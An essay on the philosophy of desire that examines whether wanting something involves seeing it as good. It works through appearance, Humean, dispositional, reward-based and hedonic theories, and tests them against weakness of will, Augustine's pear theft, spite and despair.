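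The evidence for this history of feeling is slight. The infant experiments concern vision, and Hawkins presents the parallel as a hypothesis that needs empirical work. Her claim covers only desires that we simply find ourselves with, and she leaves open whether mere whims, or appetites such as thirst, involve any impression of value. This matters for the smoker, whose craving for nicotine may be more like thirst than like a sudden wish to go for a walk.

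### Content or attitude

When someone believes that it is raining, the content of the belief is that it is raining. The believer takes this to be true, but truth is not part of the content. If it had to be, the content would be that "it is raining" is true. The believer would have to take that to be true as well, so its truth would also have to be added to the content, and so on without end. Taking the content to be true is instead part of the attitude of believing. Philosophers disagree about whether taking something to be good is part of the attitude of desiring in the same way.

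On the attitude version, which Tenenbaum favours, the content of the smoker's desire is just that she smokes, and in desiring this she takes it to be good. On the content version, goodness is part of the content, which is something like "smoking would be good". Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, attributes the attitude version to Stampe as well as Tenenbaum, and the content version to Oddie, Hawkins and Gregory.

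The attitude version fits the way we describe desires, since we say that the smoker wants to smoke, not that she wants smoking to be good. It also allows that toddlers can want milk without having the concept of goodness. But Hawkins has shown how a content theorist might allow this too, if some representations are too primitive to require concepts. For Tenenbaum, the main advantage of the attitude version is that it makes his parallel between goodness and truth exact.

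In a related proposal, as Lauria and Deonna report it, Daniel Friedrich holds that a desire has an evaluative force of its own, which consists in a feeling of need. Force is distinct from content: asserting that the door is shut and ordering that it be shut have the same content but differ in force. On this view, someone who wants a coffee feels that she must have one.

### Boswell's dilemma

Defenders of the guise of the good often say that it explains why people who act for a reason can see some point in what they are doing. Boswell argues that the attitude version can't explain this. He begins with a man called Dave, who was walking down a quiet street one night when a car approached. It seemed to Dave that he should kneel in front of it, and he did. The car stopped in time. Dave didn't recall even being sad, and some twenty-five years later he still had no idea why he did it.

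Kneeling appeared to Dave to be the thing to do, yet he could see no point in it. Boswell infers from this case that a person who acts for a reason must see some particular kind of good in the act. Kneeling would have made sense to Dave if he had thought it would save five people tied down further along the road. But on the attitude version, every desire presents its object as good in the same way, just as every belief presents its content as true. The attitude theorist therefore has to explain where the particular kind of good comes from.

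Different desires might present their objects differently, but this would make the value part of the desire's content. For example, a desire that presents a cake as tasty represents the cake as having a property, tastiness. Truth doesn't become part of a belief's content in this way, because when someone believes that it is raining, truth is a property of the proposition believed, not of the rain.

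Tenenbaum suggests that we desire things from particular perspectives, such as a gourmand's or an envious person's. Sue throws stones at Ms S's boat because she enviously wants to damage it. This explains Sue's behaviour to us, but she may not realise that she is envious, and may think only that Ms S needs humbling. In that case she can't see the point of throwing stones by way of her envy. One could add that she is conscious of the envious perspective, but Boswell replies that whatever she is conscious of is part of the content of her state. So either the particular good is in the content, which the attitude theorist denies, or Sue may have no access to it.

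Boswell's claim about consciousness is open to doubt. A short-sighted man who takes off his glasses is aware of a blur, but the street doesn't look to him like a blurry place. He seems to be aware of how he sees as well as what he sees, and perhaps Sue can likewise be aware of how she wants something.

An attitude theorist might also say that the content of Sue's desire is that Ms S is taken down a peg, and that the attitude makes this look good. Boswell can answer with an example from Philip Clark. A man sprays paint on his left shoe so that it will weigh a little more than the right one. He has no further purpose and can't see why anyone would ask for one. His desire has a definite content, and it doesn't help to add that he takes this to be good. The attitude theorist must explain why taking someone down a peg is different, which is hard to do without mentioning that it looks to Sue like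 justice or revenge.

This second point makes the dilemma serious, but it concerns action done for a reason. Someone could keep the attitude version as an account of desires and stop using it to explain why actions make sense. That would give up much of the appearance view's advantage over treating desires as brute.

### Desire and what ought to be

In "The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'", published in the collection *The Nature of Desire*, Federico Lauria proposes that to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be the case, rather than as good. This fits the idea that the world is supposed to match our desires. The world falls short when something that ought to be the case isn't, but not merely because some good thing that could exist doesn't.

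It may also explain why people seem to stop wanting what they know they already have. A man who has wanted for years to climb Mount Etna no longer wants to once he has climbed it, though having climbed it may look as good to him as ever. "Ought" does seem to stop applying, since it is odd to say that a debt ought to be paid when someone has just paid it. But someone who thinks desires are appearances of goodness can reply that the appearance remains and only our word for it changes. In Hawkins's example, a person wants to hold a kitten. Once she is holding it, she may still feel that holding it makes sense, but we no longer call this feeling a desire.

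"Ought" also seems too strong for small desires. A man who wants a biscuit needn't feel that the world falls short if he doesn't get one. Replacing appearances of goodness with appearances of what ought to be so also doesn't help with Dave's case, because kneeling struck him as exactly what he should do.

### What a nihilist could accurately want

Hazlett argues in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism* that goodness is to desire what truth is to belief, so a desire is accurate only if its object is good. He also thinks that desires can amount to knowledge and can be irrational.

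If nothing is good, no desire is accurate. A nihilist, who believes that nothing is good, is then right about value but can't accurately want anything, not even an aspirin for her headache. Hazlett's problem concerns rationality. It seems irrational to care about anything while thinking that nothing matters, so nihilism seems to require total indifference. Yet, as Gregory remarks in his review of Hazlett's book, some desires might still seem all right. A Humean can agree, because he holds that desires are never irrational, but Hazlett can't give that reply.

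Whether the nihilist is irrational depends on how far desires resemble beliefs. If a woman in the same valueless world has never doubted that friendship is good, her desire to see her friends is inaccurate, but she is no more irrational than someone fooled by a good forgery. The nihilist, however, is convinced that nothing is good. If her desires are beliefs in goodness, she contradicts herself whenever she wants lunch. If they are like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal, she doesn't, since lunch can look good to her while she believes it isn't. But this defence applies only to desire. If Tenenbaum is right about intention, then once she decides to eat, she has judged that eating is good, which contradicts her nihilism.

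A nihilist who denies only that anything is good, and accepts that there are reasons to act, could have accurate desires on Gregory's own account. In *Sortal Quality* (2025), David Hunter doubts that anything is simply good but is certain that many things are good of their sort, such as outstanding umbrellas and terrific watches. He holds that desire aims at this kind of goodness. If so, a person who rejects simple goodness might still accurately want a good umbrella. But thumbscrews can also be excellent of their sort, so if this kind of goodness were enough to make a desire accurate, a person could accurately desire something appalling.

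### Stubborn appearances and what the view rules out

Someone who knows that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal still sees them as unequal, and this does not make her irrational. If desires are appearances of the same kind, merely wanting what she believes to be worthless does not make her irrational either. This seems right about the exhausted mother, but it is harder to accept about the man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched, because he seems open to criticism before he does anything. An appearance theorist can criticise how he came to find this attractive, or his failure to resist it. An appearance theorist who wants to criticise the desire itself, as Hazlett does, must make desires more like beliefs, and the illusion then becomes a worse model for them.

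The illusion is a poor model in another respect. Once the carpenter has measured his planks, he feels no urge to trim one, even if it still looks longer, whereas the smoker who has made up her mind about smoking may still have to leave the room to keep from smoking. Perhaps appearances of value, unlike appearances of length, motivate us. If so, the motivation makes her conflict a struggle, not the clash between appearance and belief alone.

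The view also risks excluding nothing. If a thing can look good to someone who believes it bad in every respect, no evidence about her beliefs will count against the claim that it looks good to her. We can find out how the lines look by asking people to draw a matching line for each. If our only sign that smoking looks good to the smoker is that she wants to smoke, the guise of the good is as trivial as it was for Hobbes.

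Hawkins offers one way to give content to the view that desires are appearances of value. Like Quinn, she relies on the difference between an act that makes sense to the person doing it and one that feels mechanical and alien. If turning on radios feels alien to Quinn's man, he has no desire to do it in her sense. On her view, newborns have no desires either, because they can't yet single out an object to want, and anything without feelings would also have no desires.

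The view does not guarantee that people want whatever they believe to be good. Boswell imagines a miser who always judges that giving his employees bonuses would be charitable, but who is unmoved by the idea. Giving doesn't look good to him, much as a hill may not look steep to someone who has read its gradient on a map. Tenenbaum would probably deny that the miser fully believes what he says. But if the description is coherent, motivational internalism could be false even if every desire involves an appearance of value.

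Boswell's demand for a specific kind of good also implies that a smoker who sees no pleasure, relief, company or defiance in a cigarette is not smoking for a reason, however strong the pull. If she says that nothing about the cigarette attracts her but that she wants it anyway, an appearance theorist must say either that she has overlooked something or that what she has is not a desire. Gregory faced much the same choice.

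## The view that desires involve no judgement of value

If wanting something involves no judgement of its value, the smoker can believe that smoking is bad in every respect and still want to smoke, without being wrong about anything. The classic source for this view is David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume held that a passion doesn't represent anything. His anger, he says, no more refers to something beyond itself than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. For Hume, beliefs can be false because they can copy reality inaccurately, but a passion isn't a copy of anything, so it can't be false and reason can't contradict it.

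Taken literally, this goes too far, because the smoker's desire is about smoking, whereas her height isn't about anything. Hume's present-day followers usually accept that desires have objects and deny only that desiring something involves judging it good. Nomy Arpaly gives an example in her review of Neil Sinhababu's *Humean Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Alonso despises Teresa for the same traits that Spencer admires in her, and the men differ only in that Spencer wants there to be people like her and Alonso doesn't. Arpaly can't see how either man is misperceiving Teresa. Someone who thinks, like Oddie, that desires are experiences of real values will answer that one of them is, so the example works better as an illustration of the view than as an argument for it.

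### Desire as a disposition to act

The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a desire is a disposition to act. On a crude version, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, which implies that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter. On Michael Smith's version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes would bring it about. Janet wants a mango if she is disposed to look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. She can want one without doing any of these things, for instance because she is asleep or can't face going out.

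Dennis Stampe objected that someone can be disposed to do what he believes will produce an outcome without wanting that outcome. A nervous tennis player may believe that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief itself may make him serve that way, even though he doesn't want to double-fault. Some philosophers reply that a desire has the function of producing actions that satisfy it, whereas it isn't the function of the player's belief to make him double-fault.

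People also seem to want things they can do nothing about. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and care deeply about the weather but can't act at all. In "Desires without Guises", a chapter in Lauria and Deonna's collection, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker say that a Watcher who longs for snow does have a disposition to act, although her nature prevents her from ever acting on it. But they call her longing a wish rather than a desire, because she believes that nothing she could do would help. The case of a man who wants a committee to decide in his favour without any intervention from him is easier for them, because he would be disposed to stop a well-connected uncle from telephoning the committee if he heard that the uncle was about to do so.

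On Sinhababu's richer account, a desire also affects what we enjoy and notice, and a vivid picture of its object strengthens all these effects. He uses this to explain the case of Roberta, who grows up in comfort, sees a film at university about exploited workers, and starts organising a boycott. Stephen Darwall had argued that no desire she already had could explain the change. Sinhababu replies that the film upset her because she already wanted people not to suffer, whereas someone who wanted people to suffer would have enjoyed it.

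Sinhababu also holds that reasoning never changes what we want for its own sake, and sexual orientation is a good example of a desire that resists reasoning. Gregory's example of the desire for health suggests that some other desires do respond to it. A defender of the guise of the good can accept the whole explanation of Roberta's case and add that her aversion to suffering is a way of seeing suffering as bad. The Humean thinks this addition explains nothing further.

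### Velleman's argument

Wanting something seems to include being in favour of it, and it is easy to assume that being in favour of a thing means thinking it good. Velleman's *The Guise of the Good* challenges this assumption. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To desire something is to regard it as to be made true.
2. Regarding something in a certain way amounts to a judgement only if the attitude aims at getting the matter right.
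3. So desire is a judgement of value only if it aims at getting right what really is to be made true.
4. Desire has no such aim.
5. So to desire something is not to judge it good.

The first step is Velleman's account of direction of fit, and his contrast between belief and fantasy supports the second. A woman who daydreams that she has won the lottery doesn't quit her job. A daydream justifies nothing, but one belief can justify another because we hold beliefs in response to evidence.

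The fourth step relies on his claim that desire has to track what is attainable, which he thinks distinguishes it from wishing and hoping. He finds no comparable sign that desire has to track what is worth bringing about, and he concludes that a desire, like a fantasy, cannot by itself justify what we do.

On this diagnosis, the guise of the good confuses two uses of "good". Saying that the smoker regards smoking as good may only mean that she regards it as something to be made true, which is harmless. But philosophers then treat it as her judgement that smoking has value. Velleman illustrates the difference with shopping lists. A list headed "Things to buy" may record what the household needs or what its author would buy if she won the lottery. Both are shopping lists, but only the first gives anyone a reason to go to the shop.

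Donald Davidson treated desires as value judgements to explain how they give people reasons to act. Suppose a cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste. The objects of his belief and desire are "adding sage will improve the taste" and "I improve the taste", from which nothing interesting follows. If we replace the second with "improving the taste is desirable", it follows that adding sage is desirable in some respect, and the cook seems to have acted for a reason. Velleman grants that having a desire often gives a person a reason to act. But he argues that the reason may be the fact that the person has the desire, and that the person may be unaware of this fact even while the desire moves him.

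Velleman also points out that nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", although one can assume it for the sake of argument. An attitude that aims at truth can't accept something regarded as false. Likewise, if desire aimed at the good, nobody could want a thing *as* worthless or harmful, yet people in some moods seem to do so.

The fourth step is the weakest, as Velleman partly acknowledges by calling his account of the limits on desire a hypothesis. Gregory explains the same limits by saying that nobody has a reason to do what he can't do. A desire might also aim at both the attainable and the good. Velleman also allows that the aim of a belief may belong to a person's cognitive faculties rather than to the person, and that evolution may have given those faculties that aim. A defender of the guise of the good could say something similar about appetite, since we mostly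 get hungry when we need food. Velleman could answer that evolution favours survival and reproduction, which are not the same as the good. That seems fair, but it makes the fourth step depend partly on biology, not only on how we distinguish wanting from wishing.

### Wanting without an opinion about value

Döring and Eker argue from cases, some of which concern whether believing something good is enough for wanting it. One can believe that it would have been good for Mozart to live into his late seventies, but one can't now want it to have happened. Pollyanna, a relentless optimist, is sentenced to six years in prison for a theft she didn't commit and persuades herself that this is good because she will have time to read. She still doesn't want to go to prison. These cases count against the view that desiring something is the same as believing it good, but someone could accept both cases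 and still hold that we see whatever we want as good.

Three other cases are meant to challenge that claim. At the start of a long meeting, a man remembers a joke that would offend several colleagues and isn't even funny. He sees nothing good about telling it but has a faint desire to. Thomas, who is reading, wants to go to the kitchen in a while to make coffee and has never considered whether going there would be good. Pauline, who loves French cinema, wants to see a new film that has divided the critics. She will regard the evening as a complete waste if the film is bad, and she has no idea whether it is, so she suspends judgement about the value of seeing it.

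Thomas's case is the least persuasive, because he wants to go to the kitchen only as a means to coffee. Pauline may not know whether the film is good, but she presumably thinks the chance of a masterpiece counts in favour of going, just as a gambler thinks the chance of winning counts in favour of buying a ticket that will probably lose. Her case refutes the view that desiring something is believing that it will be good, but not Gregory's view that desiring something is believing one has a reason for it. The joke is a better counterexample. Gregory would have to say that the man sees some slight reason to tell it, and an appearance theorist would say that telling it looks good to him for a moment.

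Döring and Eker's main objection to the appearance view is that desires can persist when we aren't thinking about them. Thomas still wants his coffee while he is absorbed in his reading, but nothing about coffee appears to him. An appearance theorist can say that he is disposed to find the idea of coffee attractive when it comes to mind. Döring and Eker reply that he might go an hour without having this experience, and would then have wanted coffee for that hour without evaluating it. That is correct, but it isn't clear how much it matters. A sleeping man can be afraid of spiders although no spider appears dangerous to him, and this doesn't show that fear has nothing to do with danger.

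### The man with the radios

Quinn's man with the radios challenges the dispositional theory itself. He seems to meet Smith's definition of someone who wants the radios on, because he *tries* to turn them on and doesn't merely twitch toward them.

Quinn denies that the man's disposition to turn on radios gives him even a weak reason to do so, even if he would lose nothing by it. This counts against the dispositional theory. If someone wants something, it makes at least some sense for him to pursue it. A bare disposition to turn on radios doesn't make it sensible to turn them on, so it isn't a desire. Quinn adds that the man lacks the thought that his disposition leads to something good. This is a further claim, because one could agree that something is missing but disagree about what it is.

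Döring and Eker reply that adding the thought that turning on radios is good doesn't help. The man can't think it good for hearing music, because Quinn has ruled that out. If he believes it is good in itself, his behaviour is as bizarre as before, and we also have a bizarre belief to explain. The same is true if turning on radios merely *looks* good to him.

This reply is partly right, but it conflates two kinds of oddness. A man who moves out of his house because he believes it is haunted has an odd belief, but given that belief, moving out makes sense. Likewise, if the radio man believes that every radio ought to be on, we can at least see what he thinks he is achieving. Quinn's claim was that without such a belief, even the radio man can't see a point in turning radios on. A Humean has to say either that his state can be a desire even if he sees no point in acting on it, or that something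 other than a thought about value would give it a point.

Velleman's argument supports the first answer. If desires justify actions no more than fantasies do, we shouldn't expect a desire to make turning on radios sensible, and the man's failure to see a point in it is no evidence of whether he wants to do it. The drawback is that wanting a drink would no more make it reasonable to pour one than daydreaming about it would, unless something further, such as the fact that one has the desire, provided a reason.

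Smith himself later gave the second kind of answer. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, reports that Smith (2011) thought the man lacks a disposition to feel pleasure when he gets the radio on. This is a natural diagnosis, since turning on radios would seem much less strange if he enjoyed it. But enjoyment is one of the first goods a defender of the guise of the good would mention, so the Humean must explain why a man who enjoyed turning on radios wouldn't simply want to do it because he saw the pleasure as good.

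### Desire and reward

Another way to explain what the radio man lacks is to look for whatever in the brain produces the effects we associate with desire. Timothy Schroeder did this in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and *In Praise of Desire* (2014), which he wrote with Arpaly, develops the theory. They hold that to want something for its own sake is to be organised so that representing it as the case drives a particular kind of learning. They call anything that plays this role a reward, whether or not the person enjoys it or has earned it.

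The learning works by comparing two quantities. As Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes it, the brain continually predicts how much reward the next moment will bring and then registers how much has arrived. The difference is the learning signal:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected

If the brain expected 2 units and received 5, the signal is +3, and whatever the person just did becomes more likely in similar circumstances. If it expected 5 and received 2, the signal is −3 and the behaviour becomes less likely. Computer scientists train some artificial agents with much the same arithmetic. Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, a beginner who steps back at the right moment in a dance and sees his partner smile. If the smile produces a positive signal, he wants her to smile, or wants something that her smile indicates, such as her approval. The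 desire is the lasting arrangement by which such smiles produce such signals, not the momentary signal itself. The arrangement persists between signals, as a light bulb stays connected to its switch when it is off.

On this theory the radio man has no desire, because Quinn gives him only a disposition to act. Pober notes that one could change the example so that turning on radios produces the right signal. The theory would then imply that the man wants to turn them on, though his behaviour might seem just as pointless to him.

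The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that nobody learns what a desire is by hearing about reward-based learning, and that Schroeder's reward-based theory allows a creature that can't move or feel to want sunny days. Schroeder can answer that nobody learned what water is by hearing about hydrogen either. But water that didn't look or taste like water would still quench thirst, whereas it is hard to say in what sense a creature wants sunshine if sunshine neither moves it to act nor pleases it.

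Pober raises a more specific doubt with the example of Marge, who has never tasted frogs' legs, finds the thought of them disgusting, and tries them to avoid upsetting her host. She loves them. If wanting something is being set up to register it as a reward when it arrives, she seems to have wanted frogs' legs all along. Pober therefore identifies desire with the system's *expectation* that something will be rewarding, which fits Marge's case better. This should interest cognitivists because an expectation can be wrong, so on Pober's theory a desire involves something that can be inaccurate. The error would concern how rewarding the thing is, not whether it is good.

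### Schroeder's evidence from the brain

In his chapter in Lauria and Deonna's collection, Schroeder argues separately that any theory on which evaluative judgements alone move us to act conflicts with what neuroscientists know. His main target is T. M. Scanlon's view that all intentional action comes from judgements about reasons. If Scanlon is right, tracing the causes of a movement back through the brain should lead to something that could be such a judgement.

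Schroeder's example is a woman who walks into her office, sees a new book and picks it up. Seeing and recognising the book activates sensory and association areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. These areas prepare several movements at once in the motor areas, perhaps reaching for the book and saying "book". The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, hold back these movements by default. Meanwhile, the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, responds to the book as a reward, and another part of the basal ganglia compares this response with the expected reward. The result affects how much dopamine a small structure called the substantia nigra sends to the motor part of the basal ganglia. The dopamine, together with what she sees and thinks, releases one of the prepared movements. Action therefore seems to have two sources, one that looks like perception or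 belief and a reward signal that does not.

Schroeder objects to both ways a cognitivist might explain how thoughts could produce action without much help from the reward system. Thoughts might act directly on the motor areas and override the basal ganglia, but this seems to be what happens in Tourette syndrome, and people with Tourette's experience their tics as alien. Or thoughts might act through the basal ganglia with little influence from the current reward signal, but this is how habits work.

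Schroeder supports the claim about habits with an experiment in which people guessed whether arbitrary patterns predicted rain or sunshine and were told after each guess whether they were right. People with amnesia who couldn't form new memories improved almost as fast as healthy people, though they remembered nothing about the task. People with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells in the substantia nigra, remembered the task normally but kept guessing almost at random. So this gradual learning depends on the reward signal rather than on conscious memory. Most of what we do intentionally is neither a tic nor a habit, and Schroeder concludes that it needs the reward system.

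Schroeder gives three reasons to doubt that the reward signals are themselves judgements about reasons. First, people with severe Parkinson's disease struggle to start moving but still say what they have reason to do. Second, the reward system lacks the connections to other brain areas that would let us be conscious of its particular judgements or remember them, so if its signals were judgements about reasons, the ones we are aware of making wouldn't be the real ones. Third, activity in the reward system normally causes pleasure, whereas judging that one has a reason to act normally doesn't.

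A more modest proposal is that a thought about reasons counts as a sincere judgement only if it is connected to the reward system in the right way. This would explain how we can be conscious of such judgements. But colours, shapes and tastes can also trigger reward signals, which may lead someone to linger in front of an abstract painting or choose a yellow mango without, apparently, judging anything about reasons. Scanlon would have to say that lingering and choosing in these cases aren't really actions.

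The evidence from Parkinson's disease is less damaging to Gregory than to Scanlon. Gregory holds that a desire can fail to motivate, so he can say that the patient believes she has a reason to get up, and therefore wants to, but that the disease stops this desire from moving her. Any plausible theory must allow for something similar, because a paralysed patient may want very badly to get up. Schroeder can give a similar account, since half of the reward system's output comes from a neighbouring area. But then the disease shows only that desires need dopamine to produce movement, not what desires are.

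The painting and the mango are harder for Gregory to explain, because he must attribute to the person an unspoken belief that there is a slight reason, as he did with Johnny in the bath. They are easier to explain on the attitude version of the appearance view, which holds that goodness isn't part of what a desire represents. Someone who accepts that version can say that a colour looks good to a person when they see it and are drawn to it in the way the reward system makes possible, and that its looking good consists in nothing more. Schroeder describes the same connection as treating the colour as a reward. He concedes that the neuroscience doesn't settle whether this second factor is cognitive, and he presents his argument as tentative. He is probably right that human action has a source besides judgements about reasons. Whether that source evaluates anything depends on whether it can be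 wrong about the value of its object, which can't be settled by tracing its connections.

### Desire as a disposition to feel pleasure

Smithies thinks that desire usually motivates, but need not. On his theory, to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure when imagining it or displeasure when imagining its absence. The Weather Watchers can therefore want snow. Smithies also uses a variation on David Lewis's example of a madman, in which the man's pain feels just like ours but makes him keep his hand over a flame. He seems to want the pain to stop, though he is disposed to prolong it.

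The theory also explains how a person can know whether she wants another glass of wine without watching what she does, since she only has to imagine having one and notice how she feels. But the theory may count too many things as desires. A man who enjoys imagining a life alone in the woods needn't want to leave his family. Smithies replies that the man does want to leave, but only weakly. Arpaly similarly objects to Sinhababu in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that some people greatly enjoy daydreaming about things they would never do, even for a large bribe and with no risk of discovery.

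The theory requires no belief about value, but it isn't a form of non-cognitivism as Smithies understands it. He holds that pleasure evaluates its object, so we represent whatever we desire as good, through our attitude to it rather than through the attitude's content. A Humean could accept his definition of desire but deny that pleasure evaluates its object, treating it as a feeling that represents nothing. On either view, a smoker who feels no pleasure at the thought of a cigarette and no displeasure at the thought of going without doesn't want one, however reliably she reaches for the packet. On Smith's original theory, she may want it very much. Experiments in which wanting occurs without liking, or liking without wanting, bear directly on which theory of desire is right.

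## Spite, despair, weakness of will and addiction

Nobody doubts that people want things they believe to be bad on the whole. The three accounts of desire disagree about cases in which someone wants something but sees nothing good in it at all. It is hard to find an example that everyone accepts. Weakness of will, the best-known candidate, is the easiest to explain away.

### Weakness of will

A smoker weighs everything up, concludes that it would be better not to smoke tonight, and lights a cigarette anyway. Philosophers say she acts against her better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains that "better judgement" here means only her judgement about which option is better overall, which need not be wise.

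Donald Davidson's account starts from three claims, which appear in *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* roughly as follows:

1. If an agent wants to do x more than she wants to do y, and believes herself free to do either, then she will do x intentionally if she does either intentionally.
2. Whenever an agent judges x a better thing to do than y, she wants to do x more than she wants to do y.
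3. There are weak-willed actions.

The three claims seem inconsistent. Suppose the smoker judges it better to abstain than to smoke. The second claim implies that she wants to abstain more than to smoke, and the first implies that she will abstain if she does either intentionally. But she smokes intentionally.

Davidson accepts all three claims and removes the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. A conditional judgement, in the wording of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, has the form "relative to considerations C, doing A is best". An unconditional judgement is that doing A is best. A juror may likewise think that the fingerprints point to the butler without concluding that he did it. Davidson treats even a judgement relative to *all* of one's reasons as conditional. The smoker judges that abstaining is best relative to everything she knows, and that smoking is best relative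 to the calm it would bring. These judgements don't contradict each other. If she were rational, she would move from the first to judging unconditionally that abstaining is best. Instead she moves from the second to judging unconditionally that smoking is best, and she smokes.

On this reading, the second claim concerns unconditional judgements, whereas a weak-willed person acts against a judgement relative to all her reasons, so the three claims are consistent. They are also consistent with the guise of the good, because Davidson later identified intentions with unconditional judgements, so anyone who smokes intentionally has judged unconditionally that it is better to smoke. A weak-willed smoker is like a juror who thinks the evidence as a whole favours acquittal but convicts because of the fingerprints.

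Critics reply that people also seem to act against unconditional judgements. The smoker may say "I shouldn't be doing this" as she strikes the match, and she doesn't seem to mean only that her reasons, taken together, favour abstaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* says that Davidson's treatment leaves such an action, if it is possible, "wholly unaccounted for". Davidson also needs to explain why she draws her conclusion from the narrower judgement. According to *Davidson on Actions*, he answers that a strong desire causes her to do so without giving her a sufficient reason, which is possible because the mind has separate parts. But then the desire moves her further than anything she sees in the cigarette would justify, which is close to what opponents of the guise of the good believe about desires in general.

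The three accounts of desire do not need Davidson's distinction if each gives up one of his first two claims. Gregory measures a desire's strength by how weighty the person believes the reason to be, so he can keep the second claim and reject the first. On his account, the smoker wants to abstain more than she wants to smoke, but the weaker desire moves her. An appearance theorist can reject the second claim, because smoking may look better to the smoker than she believes it to be. This answer is harder for Tenenbaum to give, because he treats an intention as a verdict about what to do. Orsi points out in his survey *The Guise of the Good* that people who hold that view still have to explain how anyone can intend to act against her better judgement. A non-cognitivist also rejects the second claim, and has nothing further to explain. But on every account the smoker can see some good in smoking,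 since she expects it to calm her.

### The stolen pears

Augustine of Hippo describes a theft that seems to lack even this attraction. One night in his sixteenth year, he and some friends stripped a neighbour's pear tree. The pears neither looked nor tasted good, his parents had better ones at home, and the boys threw most of them to the pigs. In the *Confessions*, Augustine says that nothing tempted him to do wrong except the wrong itself. Yet he finds this hard to believe. If we heard of a murder, he says, we would look for a motive, such as desire for the victim's wife or property, fear or revenge, and nobody would believe that the man killed just for the sake of killing.

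Thomas Aquinas, who defended the guise of the good, thought Augustine stole the pears as a means to something else, such as impressing the other boys or breaking a rule. Schmid, in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft*, points out that Augustine offers two explanations of this sort, which don't fit together well. In one, he stole to feel free of every law, in imitation of God's omnipotence. In the other, he was ashamed of being less shameless than his friends, though a boy who wants to prove that he answers to nobody shouldn't care so much what they think.

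Augustine insists that he would never have stolen the pears alone. Gareth Matthews suggests that the other boys merely weakened his inhibitions. Schmid objects that the boys stole the pears *together*, and that a person can have a reason to join in an act without seeing any point in the act itself. On his account, each boy wanted to do something exciting with his friends, and they settled on something that made no sense to any of them.

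If this is right, the theft is a puzzle about groups more than about desire, because each boy saw a point in doing his part even though what the group did was pointless. The two motives also probably don't clash, since teenagers often want to be independent and to have their friends admire them for it.

### Spite and Milton's Satan

Someone may make a cutting remark because it will hurt. Kirwin notes that the speaker may sincerely judge the remark to be entirely bad morally and still see another kind of good in it. She might enjoy her moment of power, for example, or feel that she is getting even.

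Milton's Satan goes further when he says "Evil be thou my good". Anscombe thought even this made sense, provided one could keep asking him what was good about it. If he answers that what's good about it is that it's bad, we can ask what is good about its being bad. He might then condemn goodness as "impotent, slavish, and inglorious" and say that choosing evil keeps his liberty intact. On this reading, he rejects moral goodness for the sake of something else he thinks good.

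Velleman complains that this Satan is "rather sappy", because he still loves the good at heart. Kirwin replies that nobody who has spent much time with a person ruthlessly pursuing his own liberty and glory would choose that word. But Velleman's objection doesn't depend on the word, since he wants to allow for a Satan who opposes every kind of good, including liberty. Gregory can describe such a Satan as believing that an act's badness is a reason to do it. Orsi points out that even this Satan seems to want his conduct to be justified, though by inverted standards.

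Velleman himself accepts something similar. He holds that a person who acts for reasons must care about doing what makes sense, and that doing what is bad may make sense to someone in despair. Kirwin thinks that this preserves most of what matters in the guise of the good. Kieran Setiya rejects even the weaker claim that people must see their actions as making sense. In his example, a father flees a burning house without trying to save his family. The father says that the danger is his reason for fleeing, but that it does nothing to justify his fleeing. Setiya concludes that acting for a reason requires only a belief about what explains one's action. This may be true of action, but the father's desire is easy to understand, since he presumably sees something good in staying alive, however ashamed he is.

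### What is bad for oneself

Suppose a woman who has been cruel to her mother tears up a concert ticket because she would have enjoyed the concert. She acts on the thought that missing it will be bad for her. If she thinks she deserves to miss it, all three accounts can explain her action, as Gregory explained Jeff's wish to destroy his own project. Depending on the account, she believes she has a reason to suffer, suffering looks fitting to her, or she simply wants to suffer. In *On the Guise of the Good*, Raz (2008) allows that people sometimes act to hurt themselves, and says they conform to the guise of the good as long as they see some good in what they do.

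A harder case would be someone who takes the badness itself as her reason. Raz (2016), in *The Guise of the Bad*, distinguishes two versions of this. In the "motive version", the features that make an act bad move the agent to do it. She has no false beliefs about those features, but she need not think of them as reasons. In the "normative version", she believes the act is bad and does it for that reason. Raz thinks the normative version usually makes no sense, and that we have to look for another reason. Perhaps she wants to shock people, or enjoys harming the person for whom the act is bad.

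He makes a partial exception for an agent he calls Luciferian, who wants to defy the limits of thought. This agent knows that badness is no reason to do anything, but tries to make it a reason by acting on it, like someone who wants to add one to one without getting two. Most people who want to do something new want to make something we don't yet have a concept for, as the first writers of non-fiction novels did.

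Raz considers two descriptions of what happens. The Luciferian may come to believe, irrationally, that his choice has turned the badness into a reason, which would be an exception to the guise of the good. Or he may act out of defiance and deceive himself that he is acting for the supposed reason. Raz prefers the second description because it leaves his thesis intact, but he gives no independent way to tell which is correct.

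The choice matters less for desire than for intentional action, which Raz's thesis is about. On Gregory's view, the first Luciferian has a desire because he believes he has a reason, however confused that belief is. The second Luciferian's desire is harder for Gregory to explain, because the belief this Luciferian professes isn't what moves him. But defying the limits of thought presumably looks splendid to both of them, which is enough for an appearance theorist to explain their desires.

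### Despair and lost interest

The most realistic examples come from Michael Stocker's "Desiring the Bad" (1979). In one, described by Yao (2019) in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, a person in a foul or desperate mood may want to destroy something that he or someone else treasures, and look for whatever strikes him as a bad thing to do. Stocker also discusses people who, through tiredness, apathy or despair, have lost interest in things they still believe to be good.

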